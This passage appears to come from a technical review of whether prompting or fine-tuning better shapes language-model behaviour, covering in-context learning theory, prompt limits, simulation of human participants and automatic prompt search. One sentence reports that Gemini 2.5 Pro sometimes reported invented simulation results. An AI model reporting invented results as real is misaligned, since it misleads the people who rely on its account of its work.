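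Kuroki and colleagues then explicitly instructed nine of the models to work through four steps: update their beliefs, identify how the candidates differ, design an experiment that exposes the difference, and predict what each candidate would produce. Two language models graded the written reasoning. Grades for prediction rose in all nine models, but grades for experiment design changed less, rising in some models and falling in others. Accuracy in identifying the mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero for every model.

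The guidance improved the models' written responses but did not clearly improve their accuracy. This is not very surprising, because the instructions asked for the same four steps that the graders were looking for. The intervals are also too wide to rule out an effect on accuracy.

The standard prompt already told the models to keep track of plausible hypotheses, choose informative experiments and consider how the mechanisms would behave differently. The longer version added a procedure for pursuing those goals, so the test didn't compare guidance with no guidance. Both versions also listed all the candidate mechanisms, so the test can't show whether these models would have needed more or less guidance with a poorer description of the task.

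## What a prompt can change in a model with fixed weights

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a description of the experimental conditions or an instruction to apply Bayes' rule can only draw on abilities the model already acquired in training. Theorists have tried to work out what prompting can achieve and which tasks require further training.

### Prompting as inference about the task

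The influential paper *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats the prompt as evidence about which task the user has in mind. In one example, the prompt gives GPT-3 "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 is most likely to continue with "Polish", although nobody trained it to pick up tasks from examples, an ability known as in-context learning.

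Their explanation is that every training document has a hidden theme, or concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can use the same skill to infer what a list of examples has in common. In simplified form,

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

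Kong and colleagues' formula for the baseline response has the same structure, because it averages over all possible interpretations of the task.

Each new example multiplies the odds in favour of the right concept. However, a list of examples differs from ordinary text, since a real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and this mismatch may cancel some of the evidence. Suppose that each example fits the right concept three times as well as a rival, but the mismatch reduces this factor to two. Ten examples still favour the right concept by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that the evidence in each example outweighs the mismatch for every rival concept.

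The proof assumes that a simple random process with hidden states generates each document, that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, and that the right concept was part of that distribution. Small networks trained on artificial text of this kind did learn from examples. But larger networks learned better from examples even when they predicted the training text no better, which the theory doesn't explain. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

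### Recognising a task and learning a new one

If examples only help a model pick out a task it already knows, their answers shouldn't need to be correct. A list of film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" at random still shows that the task is to judge sentiment. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used this idea to separate task recognition from task learning, in which the model picks up a new rule from the examples. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of label:

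| Labels in the examples | Label for a glowing review | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition only |
| Consistent but arbitrary, with no description of the task | "1", for instance | Learning |

With random labels, even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but larger models and more examples helped little. Small models did poorly with arbitrary labels, while large ones kept improving with more examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, that the abilities tested by these two kinds of labels compete during training, and that stronger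 competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

The line between task recognition and task learning is not entirely clear. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might match "0" and "1" to categories it learned in training. This would be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model learns only which symbol stands for which category. The models also gained less from arbitrary labels on harder tasks. On tasks that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose more slowly with model size than it did on sentiment tasks.

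### How closely models follow the Bayesian account

Later tests found that ordinary language models follow the account only loosely. The order of a series of coin flips carries no information about the coin, so an ideal Bayesian predictor ignores it. The predictor's current forecast also equals the average of its possible forecasts after the next flip, which is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this property. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) lists other studies in which a model gave evidence more or less weight depending on where the evidence appeared in the prompt, or behaved like a Bayesian predictor only on average over many orderings.

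*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) allows for such departures by splitting a model's error in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

The Bayes gap is how far the model falls short of an ideal predictor with the same training and prompt. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that even the ideal predictor would have, and it shrinks as the prompt supplies more evidence. A fuller task description should mainly reduce the posterior variance. It can't be expected to remove the Bayes gap, which depends on how well the model uses the prompt.

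### Instructions and examples inside the model

Researchers can also look for the task inside the network. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains many attention heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector. To extract one for naming capital cities, researchers take four steps:

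1. They run the model on examples such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" and record the average output of each head at the final token.
2. They shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer show the task, then replace one head's output at a time with its recorded average. The heads that most raise the probability of "Cairo" are the important ones.
3. They add up the average outputs of these heads to get the function vector.
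4. They add the vector to the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt that doesn't show the task, such as "Egypt:" alone. If the model now answers "Cairo", the vector has conveyed the task.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the shuffled examples with unrelated text and instructions for other tasks. On prompts with no instruction or example, the resulting vectors raised accuracy across about 50 simple tasks from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

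The models used mostly different heads for instructions and examples. The lists of the 20 most important heads for each had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. This overlap is still far more than chance, since the larger models have 1,024 heads and two random lists of 20 would share 0.4 on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit may just come from adding a larger vector.

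Models further trained to follow instructions produced better instruction vectors. In several cases, adding such a vector to the original model, from before that training, also made it perform the task. The original model evidently had the ability but was worse at using it when given an instruction. The tasks took a single step and the models were small, so the experiment can't show whether a longer description and reasoning guidance would also use different heads. Davidson and colleagues also note that a common representation might exist in a form their method can't detect. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) adds that these representations don't simply become steadier and more precise as examples accumulate.

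The form of a question may also affect which facts a model can recall. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested models on the same facts in different formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For facts about official languages in one 7-billion-parameter model, it found small sets of components, each tied to one fact in one format. Removing a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts, fell by no more than 8%. Letting the model reason in writing recovered most of the loss, apparently by drawing on components tied to other formats. This could be one reason reasoning guidance sometimes helps a model that already has the facts it needs.

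### What a prefix can do to attention

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examines what prompts cannot achieve, however well written. It compares ordinary prompts with two automated versions. A soft prompt replaces words with lists of numbers that a training program adjusts while the model's weights stay fixed. Prefix-tuning inserts such numbers at every layer of the network. A prefix can do anything an ordinary prompt can, so a limit on prefixes also applies to written prompts.

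The limit comes from how attention works. The share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how well the two tokens match. A prefix adds a term to the denominator, which reduces every other token's share by the same proportion. If a token gave three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention and the prefix takes half, the words are left with 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. With a prefix of one vector, the output of the attention head changes from $t_i$ to

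$$t_i' = (1 - \alpha_i)\, t_i + \alpha_i v$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention the prefix takes and $v$ is what the prefix contributes. The prefix can therefore pull the output towards $v$, but it can't make the head compare the other words in a new way. Training can, because it changes the scores $s_{ij}$.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills from training but "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In a later version of the paper, quoted by Genewein and colleagues, they say only that prompts "may not be able to" do so. The algebra holds for a single layer when the representations of the other words are fixed. In later layers, those representations already include information from the prompt, so the prompt can affect which words the model compares. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that longer prefixes changed attention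 patterns more, and it disputes the explanation that prefix-tuning performs badly because it cannot change them.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of functions if it gets the right soft prompt. The prompt works like a table of stored answers, and the network averages the entries closest to the question. Results like this seem to contradict the limit, but here attention among the other tokens doesn't need to change, because the prompt itself contains the function. A person writing in English can't freely choose the numbers that make up a soft prompt, so the result has little bearing on written prompts.

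### Predicting coins

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, study a case simple enough to calculate the ideal answer. They train small networks on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence comes from a different coin, whose chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best forecast for another head is

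$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

The theory assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn this rule and that training has succeeded. Under these assumptions, a prompt is a series of extra flips at the start, and the network updates its predictions on them as it would on any others.

A long enough prompt will get the model to predict one coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After 20 heads and 80 tails, the forecast is 21/102, or about 0.21, and a few more flips barely change it. In the experiments, no prompt of six flips was enough, but a soft prompt of the same length was.

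A choice between two coins is harder. Suppose that one lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and that each is equally likely to be in use. A head is four times as likely to come from the second coin, so after one head there is an 80% chance that the second coin is in use. The right forecast for another head is therefore $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. This is how it compares with the predictor's forecasts, without a prompt and with a prompt of four heads and four tails:

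| Heads in a row after any prompt | Right forecast | No prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Without a prompt, the predictor's forecast is almost right after one head but much too confident after ten, because it allows for coins that nearly always land heads. The prompt improves the forecast after ten heads but worsens the one after a single head. A prompt of two heads and two tails would bring the forecast after ten heads to 0.81, but the forecast after one head would still be too low, at 0.57.

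No series of flips in the prompt can give the predictor the right belief about the coin's chance of heads $p$, which has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and nothing in between. After $a$ heads and $b$ tails, the predictor's belief is proportional to $p^a(1-p)^b$, which never has more than one peak. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails moves that peak to 0.5, which is neither coin's chance of heads.

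Retraining on sequences from the two coins fixes both forecasts because it changes the predictor's initial belief. The same updating rule then gives 0.68 after one head and 0.80 after ten. Genewein and colleagues found that retraining all the weights reached the ideal, as did applying LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to a transformer. Soft prompts of six or even 25 vectors did not. But the retrained predictor would do worse on a trick coin that always lands heads. Its forecast would stay at 0.80 however long the run, while the original's would get ever closer to 1.

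The theory's second limit applies to tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in training. A coin whose bias did not come up in training is not such a task, because the predictor can handle it like the others. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what would count for a large language model, whose training data covers an enormous range of tasks. They also describe exceptions to the first limit. In one, which they call artificial, the predictor has learned to treat the start of a sequence as a program that specifies its initial belief, so a prompt could directly give that belief two peaks.

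### Prompts as programs

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves a much more general result that resembles that exception. It shows that prompting is Turing-complete, which means that there is a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The transformer acts as a general-purpose computer and the prompt is its program. This doesn't conflict with the coin example, because the proof shows only that such a transformer exists, and a network trained on coin flips isn't one. The proof also doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces such a transformer, or that a person could find the right prompt.

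The length of a prompt also limits what it can make a fixed model do. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves that if prompts can't grow too fast with the length of the answers, no transformer can solve every possible task through prompting. A counting argument gives the intuition. There are $2^{100}$ possible answer keys for 100 yes-or-no questions, but five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow only about $2^{83}$ prompts, so most keys have no five-token prompt that produces them. A computable function may have a short program, but a list of arbitrary answers generally has no description much shorter than the list. This limits how many unrelated facts or exceptions a short prompt can convey, however it is worded.

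Yu and colleagues also prove that very long prompts tend to make a transformer give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. This can't be true of every trained model with a long prompt, since coding agents respond differently to different requests after hundreds of lines of standing instructions. The result holds with high probability in their mathematical setting, while developers write and test their prompts to avoid this failure.

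### From coin flips to written instructions

The coin predictor can read only heads and tails, so a prompt can show it examples but can't describe the task. A prompt for a language model can state that someone has chosen at random between a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. This description gives the model the two-peaked belief that no series of flips could produce. The model then makes the right forecast only if it can do the calculation.

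Filbry and colleagues tested this ability with a harder problem. They invented eight classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. In the prompt, they gave the model the starting probability of each class and described how the results of each experiment depended on the class. The model had to choose experiments and update its probabilities after each result. Without reasoning, all five open models tested soon drifted far from the correct probabilities. The probability they gave to the true class ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the correct probabilities when it was on, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. Its weights and the facts in its prompt were the same with and without reasoning, so the improvement came from the steps it wrote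 before answering.

Reasoning alone was not enough for a version of the task with no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and it sometimes reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal. Giving it this tool was enough, without a better description or more training.

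These results make it risky to apply the coin limits directly to large models. A failure with one prompt, or with direct answers only, doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The proof of Turing-completeness doesn't help in judging a particular failure either, because there may be no prompt that would make that model succeed. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt of limited length works well enough for a given transformer, even on a single question, so no known method is fast in every case. A developer whose prompts keep failing can search for a better one or retrain the model, but usually can't prove in advance which is necessary.

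## Prompting compared with training

Kong and colleagues tested only prompts, not fine-tuning or other training-time methods, and list this as a limitation. Other researchers have trained models on human answers or used human answers to search for better prompts. They rarely tried both with the same model and data, so the comparison between prompting and training is mostly indirect.

### Training a model on ten million choices

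Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They collected transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, froze its weights and added trainable adapters equal to 0.15% of the model's parameters. They trained the model to predict only the participants' choices, not the wording of the instructions. Training took about five days on one GPU.

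For each choice in the tests, Binz and colleagues looked up the probability that the model gave to what the participant actually did. They report the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, $\ell$, which converts back to a typical probability of $e^{-\ell}$:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
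| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice between three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

The experiments in the lower rows are less like the training data. The cover story changed from spaceships looking for treasure to magic carpets. In the three-option game, players learn which option pays best by trying them. The training data included such games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. It included no logic problems. Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

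This is good evidence that training can transfer to new tasks. It doesn't show that prompting would have failed, because Llama received the same transcripts as Centaur and no added guidance on how people reason.

Centaur also reproduced some of the variation in human behaviour. In the two-step task, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, others work out which choice leads where, and many do both. When Centaur played the task by itself many times, its runs included all three patterns.

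### Predicting a choice and making one

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model that predicts a participant's choices well can still be a poor substitute for the participant. Suppose the better of two options changes halfway through a game, and a participant picks A for 55 rounds and then B for 45. A rule that predicts each choice will repeat the last one is wrong only once in 99 predictions. But when the same rule is used to generate choices on its own, it picks one option and never switches.

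Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In a game of this kind, it predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Llama switched more like the simple learning model that Namazova and colleagues used as their reference. On a card-sorting test outside the training data, a specialised model beat Centaur at both prediction and play.

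The two teams disagree about the horizon task, in which players get either one free choice or six. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not show the effect the task was designed to measure, that people explore more when they have more choices left. The teams looked at different statistics, and a model can match the human average without responding to the experimental condition.

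That distinction matters for the purchasing game because each of Kong and colleagues' simulated subjects made only one decision, so a model would have no earlier choices from which to learn the person's habits. A model like Centaur would have to respond correctly to the difference between Q00 and Q50 using only the instructions and the queue.

Others object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns. These objections matter less if the goal is only to forecast an experiment, but a model that predicts well for the wrong reasons may fail when the rules change.

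### How assistant training affects simulations

Most simulations use models that have already been trained extensively for another purpose. A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across a collection of experiments with 208,021 participants, nearly every assistant model predicted people's responses less well than the base model it came from. On average, predictions were worse by 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and by 0.14 for reasoning models.

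The losses are small but have grown. Among instruction-following Qwen models, the loss rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. Centaur, by contrast, gained 0.28 standard deviations on average on experiments outside its training data, so the losses come from what developers train models to do, not from training itself.

Training on human preferences can also narrow the range of answers. Suppose 60% of people would answer a question politely and 40% bluntly, and most raters prefer the polite answer. A model trained on their ratings will tend to drop the blunt answer, which a simulation should give 40% of the time. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) finds that optimising for preferences covers less of human behaviour than giving the same human-written responses equal weight. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites several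 studies in which assistant models gave much the same answers whatever identity the prompt assigned them.

*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) concludes that many reported failures come from asking an assistant to play a person. Kang instead gives a base model a life story, which the model itself wrote in reply to an opening such as "Tell me about yourself". Kang matches these stories to the demographics of the target population. On national opinion surveys, this method produced answers closer to the human distribution than earlier persona prompts did. It is still prompting, but with a different model and a much fuller description of the respondent.

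Shorter descriptions had little effect in the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, who put facts such as age, education and questionnaire scores before each transcript. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, for both base models and assistants. This is compatible with Kang's result, because Kang measured whether a simulated population had the right mix of opinions, while Binz and colleagues measured whether a description helped to predict the person it described.

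### Training towards a spread of answers

Even training on human answers can narrow the spread of a model's answers, as Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*. A survey usually records one answer per person for each question. Suppose someone choosing a job would name salary as the main factor half the time, stability 30% of the time and personal interest 20% of the time, but the survey recorded "salary". Standard fine-tuning pushes the model's probability for that answer toward 100%. At 100%, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one is $1 - p_j$, where $p_j$ is the true probability of the recorded answer. In this example, the distance is 0.5.

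Their method, SALT, replaces the single answer with the mix of answers that similar people gave to the same question. The difficulty is deciding how similar they should be. Up to constant factors, the error is at most

$$L\,r + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n\,r^{d}}}$$

plus whatever error remains from imperfect training. Here $r$ is how far from the respondent the method looks for similar people, $n$ is the number of people who answered the question, $d$ is the number of dimensions on which they vary, $L$ is how quickly answers change as people become less alike, and $K$ is roughly how many answers are plausible. A larger $r$ brings in people who are less alike, while a smaller one leaves too few answers to estimate a distribution. SALT looks further afield when the model's own prediction is more spread out.

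Wang and colleagues asked 193 people 100 survey questions and had them distribute balls across the options to show how likely they were to choose each one. The training data contained only each person's top option. They compared Qwen3-8B's predictions with the full distributions of people it had not seen. The total variation distance was 0.57 before training, 0.40 after standard fine-tuning and 0.27 after SALT. DPO and PPO, which reward the recorded answer over the others, barely improved on the untrained model, at 0.55 and 0.54. On questions where people were nearly certain of their answers, standard fine-tuning beat SALT on this measure.

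The test used new people but the same questions, so it can't show whether the benefit carries over to new questions. SALT also treats disagreement between similar people as indecision within each of them. If half of a group would always say yes and the other half always no, SALT would teach the model that every member is undecided.

In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 174 questions from American opinion surveys and tested it on 65 new questions from another wave of the same survey panel. Their method, DVR, uses reinforcement learning with one reward for matching the respondent's answer and another for matching the mix of answers in a demographic group. If 40% of a group chose an option and the model has been choosing it for 55% of that group, the model loses 0.15 points for choosing it again.

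| Method | Accuracy, trained questions | Accuracy, new questions | Distance from human answers, new questions | Match with group differences, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.9% | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 51.6% | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| DVR | 52.4% | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning on answer distributions | 47.2% | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |

The distance is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. The last column is a correlation that shows how well the model reproduces the differences between particular groups, such as older or younger people, and the overall pattern.

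DVR raised accuracy by 12.5 points on questions from the training data but by only 1.6 points on new ones. Its improvement in the spread of answers carried over better to new questions, where the distance from the real distribution fell by about a quarter. Fine-tuning directly on the distributions matched the overall mix of answers most closely, but largely by predicting the same mix for every background. A simulation can therefore produce a realistic spread of answers while assigning them to the wrong people.

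Transfer may also depend on the subject. Nelson Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that models trained to match human distributions could also match them on new questions in the same domain. Transfer to another topic depended on how closely the two were related. Politics and trust in institutions, for example, are related topics. The training could also unexpectedly harm a model, for example by making it less creative.

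### Using human data to choose prompts

Researchers can also use human data without changing a model's weights. The 11–20 money request game is a good test case. Each of two players asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Someone who ignores the opponent should ask for 20. Someone who expects the opponent to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The spread of requests therefore shows how many steps ahead people think.

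Gao, Burtch and Lee (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, tried to reproduce the human distribution in this game with many models. Their advanced approaches included both prompting and fine-tuning, and nearly all of them failed.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, had more success with the same game by using a mixture of prompts. They wrote prompts for different depths of strategic reasoning, ran each one on GPT-4o, and chose how often to use each so that the combined answers matched the human data:

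$$P(a) = \sum_k w_k\, P_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid \text{prompt}_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of simulated subjects who receive prompt $k$. The original experiment had fewer than 200 observations, which was enough to set these shares. The mixture can include people who think one step ahead and people who think three steps ahead.

Manning and Horton illustrate the risk of fitting prompts to one set of data with a game in which people divide $20 and tend to offer between $6 and $9. The prompt "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" would fit very well, but it makes no sense if there is only $5 to divide. "You are self-interested but fair" might fit both cases. Splitting the $20 data into training and test sets wouldn't expose the bad prompt, because it would do well on both sets. They therefore check their prompts on different games.

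For comparison, the study also fitted prompts with no relevant theory behind them, such as historical figures, Myers–Briggs personality types and instructions to pick particular numbers. Some of these matched the human data in one version of the 11–20 game but failed in others. The prompts based on strategic reasoning transferred to four new games with ranges of 1–10 or 1–7, where they cut the prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without extra instructions.

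Manning and Horton then generated 883,320 games by varying the rules, the bonus and the range of choices. Some rewarded cooperation, while in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the prompts gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions, 1.38 times as much as the game-theoretic equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as an established model of limited strategic reasoning did. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole collection, but not to tasks as different as opinion surveys.

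This answers part of the concern about circular guidance in the crowdfunding game. Manning and Horton also put a theory into the prompt, but they fixed the wording and the shares months before they created the new games. The theory could have failed in those games, so a match there is much better evidence than a match with the study that supplied the explanation.

### Prompts that a model writes

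Manning and Horton wrote their candidate prompts themselves, whereas automatic methods have a language model write them. In GEPA, a model tries a set of training problems with the current prompt, reads its own attempts, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The method keeps a pool of strong prompts so that it doesn't get stuck improving a single one. The paper that introduced it, *GEPA: Reflective prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning* (2025), reported gains in mathematics and in questions that require several facts.

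The gains are less dependable in Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*. They ran GEPA and two similar methods, TF-GRPO and ACE, with three models of about eight billion parameters on five kinds of task, which makes 15 combinations. For each one, they compared the best of the three methods with the better of two simple baselines: a request to reason step by step, and a prompt with three worked examples. Only five combinations showed a statistically significant improvement:

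| Model and task | Better baseline | Best automatic method | Its gain over its own starting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, finding a name in a list | 80.5% | 93.3% | +7.4 |
| Gemma 4, following instructions | 39.8% | 46.7% | −1.2 |
| Ministral 3, finding a name in a list | 62.0% | 71.4% | +9.4 |
| Ministral 3, following instructions | 28.5% | 36.7% | +0.8 |
| Ministral 3, questions needing several facts | 27.1% | 31.3% | +3.1 |

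In both instruction-following rows, GEPA's starting prompt was already far better than the baselines, and the search barely improved it or made it slightly worse. Only three of the 15 combinations therefore show a clear benefit from the search itself. This count is generous, because Zhang and colleagues picked the best automatic method for each row after seeing the test results.

The methods worked better when a model's mistakes were similar. Finding a name in a list is always the same question with different names, so one piece of advice can correct many errors. Across all the experiments, gains tended to be smaller when mistakes were more varied (a correlation of −0.5). Some of the gains had little to do with reasoning. Ministral often gave a correct answer inside a long sentence, which the automatic scoring marked as wrong, and the new prompts included an instruction to be brief. When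 Zhang and colleagues used a language model to extract the final answers, the gains shrank substantially.

Larger and newer models didn't reliably benefit more. In tests with Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters, automatic prompts helped consistently with the name lists but not with mathematics. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any of the models, so their results are evidence that automatic prompt search is unreliable, but not that reinforcement learning would have done better.

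### Two remedies for shortened reasoning

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) offers a more direct comparison because it tries both a prompt and fine-tuning on the same problem, which is that reasoning models reason less when a prompt contains irrelevant text. With long passages of Shakespeare in front of olympiad mathematics problems, the models wrote much shorter chains of thought and made more mistakes. They identified the plays as irrelevant and moved on, but were then less likely to double-check their answers.

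The first remedy was a prompt that asked for maximum effort:

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy with Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Standard | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Maximum effort | 74.4% | 70.5% | 28,755 | 15,960 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Standard | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
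| Gemma 4 31B | Maximum effort | 73.8% | 70.9% | 10,624 | 7,198 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Standard | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Maximum effort | 73.9% | 61.8% | 27,525 | 13,494 |

The request had almost no effect on the shortening. Whichever instruction it was given, gpt-oss-120b wrote about half as much with Shakespeare in the prompt as without it. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Qwen and Gemma regained some of the accuracy they had lost, while gpt-oss-120b became less accurate, but with 400 problems, differences of two to four points could be chance.

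For the second remedy, Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B on reasoning examples, most of which had irrelevant text in front of them. They tested it on the easier benchmark MATH-500:

| Text in front of the problem | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Reasoning tokens before fine-tuning | Reasoning tokens after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 96.1% | 2,671 | 2,869 |
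| 16,000 tokens of unrelated chat | 92.2% | 94.5% | 1,781 | 2,674 |
| 32,000 tokens of unrelated chat | 89.1% | 89.8% | 1,611 | 2,606 |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4% | 93.8% | 1,908 | 2,806 |

Fine-tuning largely restored the length of the model's reasoning. With Shakespeare in the prompt, the model wrote 98% as much as it did without it, up from 71% before fine-tuning. But irrelevant text still lowered its accuracy. The loss shrank from 3.1 to 2.3 points with Shakespeare and grew from 5.4 to 6.3 points with the longer chat. The model had learned to keep writing, but the extra reasoning was less useful than it was for a problem on its own.

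Fine-tuning and prompting were tested on different models and benchmarks, so these results don't show that fine-tuning works better. The effort prompt was also very general and didn't specify which checks to make.

Another of their experiments suggests a simpler solution. They took the chains of thought that Gemma had written with Shakespeare in the prompt and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy was 68.3% when the plays stayed in the prompt and 71.8% when they were removed. For Qwen, the figures were 68.5% and 69.3%. If a developer can tell which text is irrelevant, deleting it may help more than asking the model to recheck its work.

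### Persistence, cost and reversibility

Training has a clearer advantage when a behaviour has to last. *Open Character Training* (2025) fine-tuned open models to adopt personalities, such as a humorous or a caring one. The trained traits held up better than traits set by a system prompt when the models were later given prompts designed to break them. This is probably because a system prompt is only one piece of text in the context, and later text can contradict it.

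The same persistence can be a disadvantage in a simulation, where one model may have to play a thousand people. A trait that survives attempts to remove it could show up in all of them. With prompts, a researcher can give each simulated subject a different description and discard it afterwards.

Prompting also takes fewer resources to try. Zhang and colleagues note that training can require large sets of human preferences or hundreds of thousands of trial runs. Centaur needed only modest computing, and the human data were the expensive part. But the model has to process a prompt every time it is used, which training avoids. If 500 words of guidance go into each of a million simulated decisions, the model has to process 500 million extra words.

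A developer can undo a prompt by deleting it, but undoing ordinary fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights. Adapters are nearly as easy to undo as prompts because they leave the model's own weights unchanged. Removing Centaur's adapters, for example, restores the original Llama model. While in place, adapters can still affect other tasks, as Nelson Jo's finding about creativity suggests, though Centaur's scores on general benchmarks held steady.

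### When to blame the prompt

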